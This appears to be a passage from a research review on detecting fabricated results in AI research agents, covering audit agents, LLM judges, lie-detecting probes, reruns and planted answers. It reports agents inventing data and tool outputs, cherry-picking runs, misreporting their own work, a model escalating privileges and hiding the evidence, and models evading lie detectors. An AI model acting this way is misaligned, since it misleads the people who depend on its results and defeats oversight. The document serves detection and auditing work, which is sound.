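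Queen and colleagues got much better results with DiscoveryAgent, the research system whose snapshots let its developers undo a use of test data. It saves every question, report and version of the code in an ordered record, and a separate audit agent can search that record, rerun an analysis or test a claim. To test the auditor, the researchers corrupted 25 of 50 claims from each system they compared. On DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor had an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. In this test, an auditor that flagged every claim would score 67%, and one that made two mistakes in 50 would score about 96%.

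On the same scale, Luo and colleagues' auditor scored 48% from the paper alone, which is worse than flagging everything, and 75% with the records. The difference from DiscoveryAgent may come from a stronger auditor or better-organised records, but the task was probably also easier, because a corrupted claim contradicts an otherwise sound record. If an agent invents data and then analyses them correctly, the paper and the record agree, and the auditor has to notice that the data have no source.

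Scientists who worked with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Evidence from research done by people is less encouraging. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared ways of assessing whether results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Help with searching may be more useful for auditing an AI agent's project, which usually leaves far more material than a social science paper.

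### What happens when the judge changes

A language model that grades other models' work can be consistent but wrong. GPT-6 Astra changed its integrity verdict between gradings for only 11 of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*. But OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's two agents earned 17 of the 21 passes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it.

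To see how much the verdicts depend on the judge, they had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

Claude Opus 5.5 was made by Anthropic, as were four of the nine agents, but it also judged the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin. This is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's verdict wasn't simply bias towards its own maker's agents. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models) in the same order, but two random rankings of three groups would match one time in six.

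The number of passes is much less stable than the ranking, partly because a paper must pass every integrity question, and the average paper has about 18. If the questions were independent, a judge that fails papers on 5% of questions would pass about 40% of papers, and a judge that fails them on 10% would pass only 15%.

The judges agreed on 81% of the individual integrity questions. Because most answers are passes, two judges grading at random with the same pass rates as these two would still agree about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38. When either judge graded a paper again, it repeated at least 93% of its answers, so random variation in grading doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

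Alfaqeeh and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models, because the judges also ran in different software with different access to files. The comparison also doesn't show which judge was right. Finding out would require having people examine the disputed papers, or testing the judges on papers with known fabrications.

It is also unclear what both judges missed. GPT-6 Astra almost never reported hard-coded values, although Qiu and colleagues found them in several *PRBench* tasks. The agents in *Into the Unknown* may have avoided them, or the judge may be bad at noticing them. A flag is easier to verify than a pass, because for a flag the judge has to give a reason and point to evidence, which a person can check. A pass might mean only that the judge never opened the right script.

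### What written reasoning leaves out

Agents sometimes come close to admitting misconduct in their written reasoning. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that in InnovationEval, the case study in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs, the transcripts showed that the agents were aware of the practice. Without the transcripts, an auditor could have counted the runs but might have attributed their omission to careless writing.

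The absence of a confession is much weaker evidence. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Suppose it used to take 100 shortcuts and admit 90, and now takes 80 and admits 40. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would see a drop of more than half, although the real number fell by only a fifth.

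An outside auditor usually doesn't know whether a developer has trained a model this way, deliberately or by accident, and so can't tell how much to trust a clean transcript.

A model's account of its own work can also be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that language models under pressure can strategically misreport what they did, and that research agents may defend explanations their own data contradict.

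An agent could also invent an obstacle, such as a library incompatibility that made a method fail. A reader who believes this may give up on a method that works. An auditor can check the log, which should contain the error message if the failure was real. An agent that doesn't try very hard is harder to detect, because every command it ran may be genuine.

### Why logged actions are stronger evidence

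An agent has to run a command to put an invented number in a result file. If a separate program records every command, the agent can't keep that command out of the log, but it can leave it out of its written reasoning. Training that penalises admissions could also change what the agent writes without changing what it does. An auditor can rerun a logged command to see whether it gives the same output, but has no similar test for a stated motive.

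None of this applies to a log that the agent writes itself, because such a log is only the agent's account of what it did. Claude Opus 4.8 recorded that every method in its measurement study had ten runs, but the files showed that this was wrong. Auditors should treat an agent's progress notes, completion reports and summaries as they treat its reasoning.

An agent's written reasoning can make it look guilty as well as innocent. For example, a transcript might contain the sentence "I'll fill this table with random numbers for now". The published result is sound if the log shows that the agent later ran the real analysis and overwrote the table. If the log shows no later run, the sentence identifies the fabricated table.

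The agent's written reasoning is therefore most useful for deciding where to look, while the code and log are most useful for working out what happened, though not why. The same call to a random-number generator could come from an agent that meant to deceive or from one that forgot to remove test code, and the agent's explanation may be no more reliable than the rest of its text. Probes are meant to avoid this reliance on the agent's text by measuring the model's activations instead.

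## Reading the model's internal activations for signs of dishonesty

A model that invents a result may represent it internally as false, even if this never appears in its written reasoning. Researchers look for such signs with probes, which take little compute to run and have detected lies very well in some tests. But no published study seems to have tried a probe on fabricated research results, so it is not known whether probes would work as well there.

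### How a probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Call the list for one token at one layer h. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in h by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

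score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose h has only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5, −0.5 and 2, and b is −3. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 3, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 4.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82. A token with activations of 0.5, 1 and 0.2 would score 0.09.

To find the weights, researchers record activations from many honest and dishonest examples. A program then adjusts w and b until dishonest examples score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. Researchers also have to choose a layer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried layers about one fifth and about two thirds of the way through a model, and neither was consistently better.

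The probe also needs a threshold, because a score of 0.82 doesn't mean an 82% chance of a lie. One way to set it is to run the probe on 10,000 ordinary honest answers and pick the score that only 100 of them exceed. This gives a false-positive rate of 1%, but only for text similar to those answers.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with having another language model read the full output, and cites work in which probes detected problems earlier than text classifiers did.

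### Where to read a probe in a research run

The obvious places to probe the model's activations are the step at which the agent writes a result file and the sentence in the paper that states the result. The result file is probably the better choice, because an agent might fill it with random numbers early in a run and read it back many hours later with no record of where the numbers came from. It would then report them in good faith, and a probe on the paper's text should detect no dishonesty.

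Code is harder to judge than prose, because a script that draws random numbers doesn't assert anything. One solution is to insert a question after each of the agent's tool calls, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do in *Telling FIBS*. They fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally. For a research agent, the question could be whether an experiment produced every value in the file, though nobody seems to have tested this.

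Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an auditor can do this later by feeding the complete transcript back in, which reproduces the activations almost exactly. With a closed model, the auditor needs the developer's help. The auditor can also replay a closed model's transcript through an open model, but the open model is only reading the claims and may lack information that the closed model had when it wrote them.

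### Early results and other kinds of lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in other situations, including insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the deception in the insider trading case as spontaneous. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

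The study also reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The probe judged each answer by the average score of its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the honest answers. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

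Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released *Liars' Bench*, a collection of several kinds of lies told by open-weight models. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. Moustafa and colleagues trained a linear probe on examples of direct factual lies and tested it on four parts of the collection. The AUROC was 0.76 at the earlier of two layers and 0.84 at the later one when a model had to convince a user of something false about itself, but only 0.14 and 0.13 when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous.

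An AUROC that low means the probe nearly always scored the lies lower than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of those denials reached about 0.95 on the other half, so the activations differed between lies and honest answers, but not in the way the first probe had learned.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* found an even more complete reversal. Probes trained to read the true answer while a model was answering correctly had an AUROC near zero on a model rewarded for answering falsely. In the training examples, the true answer and the model's answer were always the same, so the probes could have learned either. Adding deceptive examples to the training data raised the AUROC to 1.000. A probe for research agents would likewise need training examples in which the reported result differs from the real one.

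Some of the poor scores may come from the benchmark itself, because it is hard to show that a model believes the opposite of what it writes. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check one part of *Liars' Bench*, and it disagreed with the label on 34% of the answers labelled as lies. They therefore trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing academic citations, and kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed that the model knew what it was hiding.

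On these models, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell to 0.52, from 0.85 on models that had merely been told to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still partly rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe on answers to the question "did you lie in the last message?", and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

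### Probes on agents at work

The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on 152,980 transcripts that were far more varied than those in earlier work. They wanted the probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they defined as statements the model believes are false. In nearly all the training examples, the falsehood contradicted either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so they could label it without guessing what a particular model believed.

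They tested the probes on agents doing an ordinary task, and some of the agents were also told to carry out a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. Some probes were more complex than linear ones and combined activations from several layers and many tokens. The best reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly ahead of language models that read the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). The lead was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the biggest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the dishonest steps than the language model Kimi K3 did.

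These agents had explicit instructions to do something hidden, but an agent that fabricates data after a failed download usually has no such instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds using honest steps from the test itself, which an auditor can't do without a similar collection of honest runs.

One test involved the citation-inventing habit from *Did you lie?*. The probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 when judging whether the model lied in denying the habit, but it didn't have to identify the invented citations.

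In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study behavior closer to fabricating results. They gave nine models everyday computer tasks that involved pressure or an obstacle, then compared the agents' reports with records of their actions. In one task, GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return goods bought on Amazon. The system recorded errors and no successful returns, but the model made up tool output with specific return numbers and reported success.

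The researchers replayed Gemini transcripts through a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 transcripts with a false claim and 295 without. It caught only 7 of the 37 when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 21 at 2%, and all of them at 5%. Because the activations came from a different model, the test shows that a probe can detect a false report, but not that it can detect what the agent knew. The labels also came from a Gemini model and may contain errors.

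A first test on real research would be fairly easy to set up. Kimi K3 is one of the nine agents in *Into the Unknown*, and Hollinsworth and colleagues, who also probed Kimi K3, have released their probes. Where complete transcripts of its research runs are available, somebody could replay them through the model and compare the probes' scores with numbers that people have already traced by hand.

### Which false results a probe could detect

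A probe for knowing falsehoods can work only if the model represents the claim as false, so it can't detect many of the errors in agents' papers.

| False result | When a probe might detect it | When it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The agent has just seen that the data are missing | The model writes a plausible number without representing it as false |
| Simplified or hard-coded calculation | The agent describes it as the full method | The agent treats the shortcut as an acceptable version of the method |
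| Misattributed number | The agent knows that the number belongs elsewhere | The agent sincerely mixes up two runs |
| Work claimed but never done | The agent knows that it skipped the work | The agent relies on a faulty completion check |
| Best of many runs | The agent claims there was only one run | The agent reports a true score and omits the others |

The best candidate for detection with a probe is a case like the empty sensor file, from which Claude reported 2,400 rows of readings. The claim contradicted what the model had just read, and the training transcripts from Hollinsworth and colleagues contain many such contradictions. In contrast, Claude Fable 5's "41/41" came from a check that returned that count, so a probe might have found nothing wrong.

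The biggest gap in lie detection is misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers in *Into the Unknown* are real values reported for the wrong thing. If the agents didn't realize they had mixed them up, even a perfect lie detector would miss most of the wrong numbers in those papers.

Claude Opus 5's record fits this explanation. In *AgentDecept*, the judge reached a verdict on 472 of Opus 5's runs and found no deception in any of them. Yet all 15 of its research papers failed the integrity check, and 14 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. Many of these false numbers may be mistakes that the model never noticed, although the difference could also be because the everyday tasks in *AgentDecept* were much shorter.

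Selective reporting is another problem because every reported number can be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that are misleading but true. Asking the agent whether it left out any runs might help, since answering "No" would be a direct falsehood if it had.

### False alarms over thousands of steps

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe will raise about 40 false alarms over a run of 4,000 honest steps. If the run also contains five fabricated steps and the probe catches all five, only one flag in nine will be correct. Reducing the false alarms to about one per run would require a rate of 0.025%. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of steps known to be honest, and the stricter threshold needed to reach it would miss more fabrications.

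The same problem affects much shorter runs, such as those in *AgentDecept*, which averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs at least once. At a 5% rate, where the probe caught every false claim, it would flag 56% of honest runs.

Reading the probe only at steps that report results greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If 50 of the 4,000 steps write a result file or state a result, a 1% false-alarm rate per step gives an average of half a false alarm per honest run. About two in five honest runs would still have at least one.

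However, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. Agents often test scripts on made-up data, and a probe might flag every such step because the data are fake, even though the agent never reports them as real. Asking a more specific question may reduce this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that general questions about misbehaviour caused false positives on the longer of their two sets of tasks, so for those tasks they asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" instead. An auditor can ask an equally specific question about where a number came from, but has to know in advance what kind of fabrication to ask about.

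### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words, whereas a probe scores one property chosen beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build such an autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. It requires no examples of lies, so the descriptions can mention a problem that nobody thought to look for.

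Anthropic has used the method to audit models before releasing them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested the method on silent fabrication. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that depended on a tool that didn't work, and kept the cases where it made up a fact or status without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the records as fake. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of their method.

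The descriptions can also be false, because training rewards them for helping to reconstruct the activation, whether or not each claim is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description might therefore show that the agent is writing a table of accuracies, but not reliably show whether the agent believes the experiments took place.

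Describing every token of a long transcript also takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This also made fabrication easier to detect, but the signal weakened once the stretch was longer than the fabricated passage. Averaging could easily hide one invented number in a long table of real ones.

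In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the company runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He explains that the company wants them because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the information a monitor needs may never appear in the text.

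### Training against the probe

Penalising a model whenever a probe flags it carries the same risk as penalising admissions in its written reasoning. The model may keep fabricating data while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects it. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or able to evade the detector.

Even without using the probe's score as a reward, a developer can create the same pressure by choosing the version of a model with the fewest flags, because this also favours versions that the probe fails to catch. To check for this, the developer can train a second probe on different examples and not use it to train the model or choose between versions. If the first probe's flags become rare while the second still finds many, the model has probably learned to evade the first. Both probes could still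 fail if they rely on the same pattern in the activations. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to evade a detector, but they suggest it as a next step.

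## Repeating the experiment and planting known answers

Statistical tests, file searches, code audits and probes all look for traces of how a false result was produced, so a fabrication that leaves none will pass them. Repeating the experiment doesn't depend on traces, because it compares the reported result with a new one. If an agent reports 94% accuracy for a method that can't reach it, a repeat will show this however convincing the fabrication is.

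Rerunning the agent's own scripts is a weaker check, because it may reproduce the fabrication. A script that draws 200 patients' scores from a random-number generator with a fixed seed will produce the same invented scores every time. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which describes a system for testing research claims, warns that replaying saved evidence checks a recorded computation and is not a new experiment. When agents in that study ran new experiments on other researchers' released code, they found that one paper stated a temperature setting for its method that its code didn't use.

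It is better to run the code on new inputs, and better still to write new code from the paper's description. If a program written from scratch gives the same number, the agent is unlikely to have made it up, unless the right answer was easy to guess.

### What a repeat needs

An exact rerun needs the code, its settings, the random seed, the input data and the same software versions. It should take place on a clean machine that the agent can't reach, with the raw data downloaded again from their source. Otherwise, a script that loads a saved result whenever it finds one will seem to reproduce that result without recomputing it.

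Developers often release only part of what others need to repeat an experiment. Of the 24 research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 20 (83%) had released their code and 17 (71%) their prompts, but only nine (38%) had released seeds or execution traces. The survey didn't test whether the released code still runs. Without the seed, an outsider can repeat an experiment but can't expect exactly the same numbers.

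In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had an agent that used an OpenAI model write five papers based on public data and required it to supply a single command that regenerated all the reported numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran each draft on a copy of the records and reproduced the numbers in all five. Each review took 20 to 73 minutes, compared with the 6.5 to 11.7 hours the agent had spent on each draft. Because the agent wrote the command itself, the match shows that the numbers follow from its code and data, but not that the data are sound.

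### How many results to rerun

Rerunning everything usually costs too much, so a checker can rerun a random sample. If a share f of the results is false, each randomly chosen result is sound with probability 1 − f. The chance that a sample of n results includes at least one false one is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the results are false, 22 reruns give a 90% chance of hitting at least one. If 5% are false, it takes 45.

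A rerun may also fail to expose a false result, for example because the invented value is close to the true one. If a rerun exposes a false result with probability s, f in the formula becomes f × s. The table gives the number of reruns needed for a 90% chance of catching at least one false result.

| Share of results that are false | Reruns recognise every false result | Reruns recognise 80% | Reruns recognise half |
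|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 22 | 28 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 57 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 287 | 460 |

These figures assume a very large collection of results. If a single paper has 40 results and four are false, 17 reruns are enough, because the checker never draws the same result twice. But if only one of the 40 is false, 17 reruns will find it 43% of the time. The whole paper may depend on that one result, so it makes sense to always rerun the main result and sample from the rest.

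The checker should wait until the agent has submitted the paper, then draw the sample from the results in it rather than from a list the agent supplies. Such a list may be incomplete, as Claude Fable 5's list of runs was.

### When an honest result doesn't repeat

Suppose a model's accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A paper reports 82% from a single run, and a rerun with a different seed gives 80%. The difference between two genuine runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so a gap of at least two points will occur about 16% of the time. If the checker does ten reruns and they average 80%, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Further reruns help little, because the paper's figure came from a single run that may have been lucky.

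An agent that reported the best of 30 such runs would also report a result about two points too high. Rerunning the experiment can't show whether the agent got lucky or picked its best run, but a complete log can.

Statistical significance is an even less reliable guide. If an honest experiment gives a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true effect is as large as the reported one, an identical repeat has only about a 50% chance of being significant. The checker should compare the two effect sizes and their uncertainties, not whether both results were significant.

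*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared 52 pairs of runs that used the same AI agent and differed only in the seed. Three pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Honest results can also change when the repeat uses different hardware or software, or when a company updates the model behind an online service. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends recording model versions and measuring how much results vary from run to run. Without that measurement, a checker can't tell how large a mismatch must be to count as suspicious.

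### Planting known answers

A checker can also prepare a test before the experiment starts, by including an item whose correct answer is hidden from the agent.

| Planted item | What an honest, competent agent should report | What else could explain a wrong answer, apart from invention |
|---|---|---|
| A sample with a known value | That value, within measurement error | A badly calibrated instrument or a faulty method |
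| Data with no real effect | Usually no effect | A mistake in the analysis, or chance |
| The same sample twice, under different labels | Two readings that are close but rarely identical | A mix-up between samples, or a copied reading |

Physicists use a similar method, called salting, to prevent their expectations from influencing an analysis. In the LUX search for dark matter, researchers added about 100 fake events to the detector's data and kept the list in a restricted database until the analysis was finished, according to *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019). *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) describes another experiment, in which researchers replaced some of the events with 393 artificial ones. After the analysts filtered the data, 105 of the artificial events remained in the region where a real signal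 would appear.

The fakes have to be believable, and *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) describes this as the main difficulty. LUX made its fake events from real calibration data. An item planted for an AI agent likewise needs ordinary file names, dates and formatting. Published datasets are a poor choice because the model may have memorized the answer. An agent can also easily spot two copies of the same data file unless the checker changes something harmless, such as the row order.

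An agent that recognises the planted items could do those properly and invent the rest. Under the spot-check formula, an agent that invents 10% of its results has a 90% chance of inventing a result for at least one of 22 planted items. If it recognises half of the planted items and does those properly, the checker needs 45 for the same chance.

A checker can create data with no real effect by shuffling the labels. *CONFIRM* (2026), a study of AI agents in brain imaging, randomly reassigns the diagnoses in some tests, so any difference between patients and healthy people is noise. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents sometimes gave a strong "yes" when the data contained no effect. Nearly all of these answers arose because the agent either took a high p-value as a sign of significance or tried several models and believed the most significant result. These agents had analysed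 the data, but badly, and a checker needs the code and log to distinguish such mistakes from an invented finding.

A planted effect must also be large enough to find. *Attributing Security Outcomes* planted effects of known size in its comparisons. In one setting, the statistical test detected an effect of two percentage points in 28% of trials, three points in 65%, and five points in all of them. An agent may therefore miss a two-point effect without having done anything wrong.

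A single pair of duplicate samples is weak evidence, because invented values can agree by chance. Suppose readings from different patients have a standard deviation of 10 units, while repeated readings of the same sample have a standard deviation of 2. Two real readings of one sample will be within 5.7 units of each other about 95% of the time. Two values invented separately, with the right average and spread for the patients, will be that close 31% of the time. If the checker plants five pairs and requires at least four to agree, real readings will pass 98% of the time and invented values about 3.5% of the time.

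### A matching answer for the wrong reason

A repeat can confirm every number in a paper whose conclusion is wrong. In one of Fujimura's runs, the agent studied whether a set of satellite data helps to match wetlands that have similar water levels through the year. The reviewer's rerun produced a paper that was byte-for-byte identical to the agent's. But the agent had also run control experiments, including one with the satellite data randomly shuffled, and these changed the results as much as the real data did. The abstract reported the change without mentioning this. After the review, the agent rewrote its conclusion to say that it hadn't established any benefit from the satellite data.

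In *Position* (2026), coding agents used Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter, to look for a way to distinguish electrons from muons. One good method was already known: measuring how much of the light arrives in the first nanosecond or so. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and in 3 of 8 with two older Gemini models, the agent reached a result that looked right but explained it wrongly. The conference abstract gives 4 of 8 for the older models, apparently because it includes a run that the full paper counts as an outright failure.

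Three of the agents measured how much light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration, instead of in the first nanosecond. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. The difference came from the amount of light. A typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late, which makes the event longer, so more of its light falls within the first quarter. In the first nanosecond, muons had the larger share, 0.37 compared with 0.17 for electrons.

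Anyone who reran the code at 10 metres would have got the same numbers as the agents and might have accepted their explanation. At 25 metres, the difference between the particles disappeared, and both had a share of 0.51.

*Position* therefore proposes using the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a setting the agent didn't use to support it, then comparing the prediction with simulated data for that setting. A new simulation is needed only if the agent hasn't already run one there. This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations, and in all four the agent's own results already contradicted what it had written. Exposing the other three required applying the known method to the same data, which nobody could do for a new discovery. The researchers designed these checks after finding the errors, so catching all seven is only weak evidence of how many errors the checks would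 catch elsewhere.

None of these seven cases involved invented data. But testing a new setting also helps detect fabrication, because an agent that typed in values for the published settings has no values prepared for the new one.

### Making agents try to refute their claims

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want research by agents to routinely include attempts at refutation. They worry that agents can produce plausible analyses much faster than anyone can check them. To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link.

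The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported practically no change, but it gave its result per 1 nmol/L. Converted to 10 nmol/L, its confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first agent's estimate. Fa and Culjak nevertheless regard the two conclusions as conflicting.

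*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) offers stronger evidence for the same concern. Agents assigned different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with their personas' beliefs. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Rerunning an agent's analysis wouldn't reveal the problem, because the numbers follow from the choices the agent made.

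Fa and Culjak propose treating a result as incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Journals would require an analysis that others can run, and reviewers could have an agent try to refute its main claim. Claims based only on existing data would remain hypotheses until an experiment confirmed them. The main argument for the proposal is that if an agent can produce an analysis for almost nothing, it can also produce the most relevant attempts to refute it. A 2025 system called POPPER already designs series of tests that try to refute a hypothesis while limiting the rate of false confirmations, but it works only with existing databases.

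More tests on the same dataset are of limited use against fabrication. If an agent invented the data to show a benefit, every reasonable analysis may find that benefit. Refuting the result then requires new measurements, or at least data from another source.

It would also be safer to have someone other than the agent, or at least a different model, choose the tests and judge the results. An agent could pick easy tests or claim to have run tests that it never ran, and even an honest agent may not act on the outcome. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents reach their results. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that even with clear contrary evidence, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

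### Repeating laboratory work

Code can be rerun on another computer, but repeating a chemical reaction takes materials, instruments and time. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues distinguish verification, which asks whether a procedure was carried out correctly, from validation, which asks whether the result is true of the physical world. Validation requires measurements, and they recommend checking the most consequential steps with ones that the agent doesn't control.

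Sometimes the original instrument files are enough to settle a dispute. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Other scientists questioned whether it had identified them correctly and whether they were new. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the training data, then confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 by re-examining the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand. Diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four, so resolving them would take a different measurement on a retained sample or a new batch. The correction concerned how real measurements were interpreted, not fabricated data.

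Keeping part of each sample lets another laboratory measure it without repeating the synthesis. If the readings agree, the original measurement was probably real. Making a new batch also tests whether the published procedure works, but it costs more and can fail for reasons other than fabrication, such as an impure ingredient.

Remeasuring retained samples can also expose real measurements attached to the wrong samples, which no test of the values alone can detect. Liang and Liu (2026), in *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, simulated such mix-ups in an automated laboratory that uses each result to choose its next experiment. In one simulation, the laboratory searched for better versions of a fluorescent protein, and the researchers swapped measurements so that a poor group of proteins appeared to perform well. The laboratory then used 36 to 47 of its 500 experiments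 on that group, compared with about three if it had chosen at random. The same number of random swaps had almost no effect. A systematic error, such as a block of labels shifted by one position, is therefore more dangerous than scattered mistakes.

Liang and Liu suggest pausing the laboratory when it concentrates unusually heavily on one group of candidates. In the protein simulation, pausing blocked nearly all the misdirected experiments when the researchers specified the group in advance. When they didn't, it blocked only about two thirds and raised false alarms. The laboratory may have a good reason to concentrate on one group, so someone still has to check the labels or remeasure the samples.

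Robots can also fail without recording an error. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) added a camera to a common low-cost pipetting robot that can't sense whether it has picked up any liquid, then tested the system with deliberate failures. It detected a missing pipette tip in all five trials and an incomplete transfer of coloured dye in three of five trials for each colour. It missed all five incomplete transfers of water, which was barely visible on camera. An agent that relies on the robot's log could therefore report, in good faith, an experiment that didn't take place as described.

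Blank samples help catch errors like these. In tests that copy DNA to detect it, laboratories include a control with no DNA, which should give no signal. A reused pipette tip can contaminate this control, and Setty and colleagues found this mistake in two of 11 published protocols they had initially taken to be correct. A signal in the blank is therefore more often a sign of contamination than of fraud. But if an agent reports no signal in the blank when the protocol should have contaminated it, the checker has a reason to look at the raw instrument file.

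When another laboratory repeats an experiment, the result no longer depends only on the first laboratory's instruments and staff. The second laboratory should receive coded samples and not know the expected values. *Physical AI* (2026) describes InternLab, a planned network of laboratories that would record each sample's identity and the version of the procedure so that other sites could reproduce the work.

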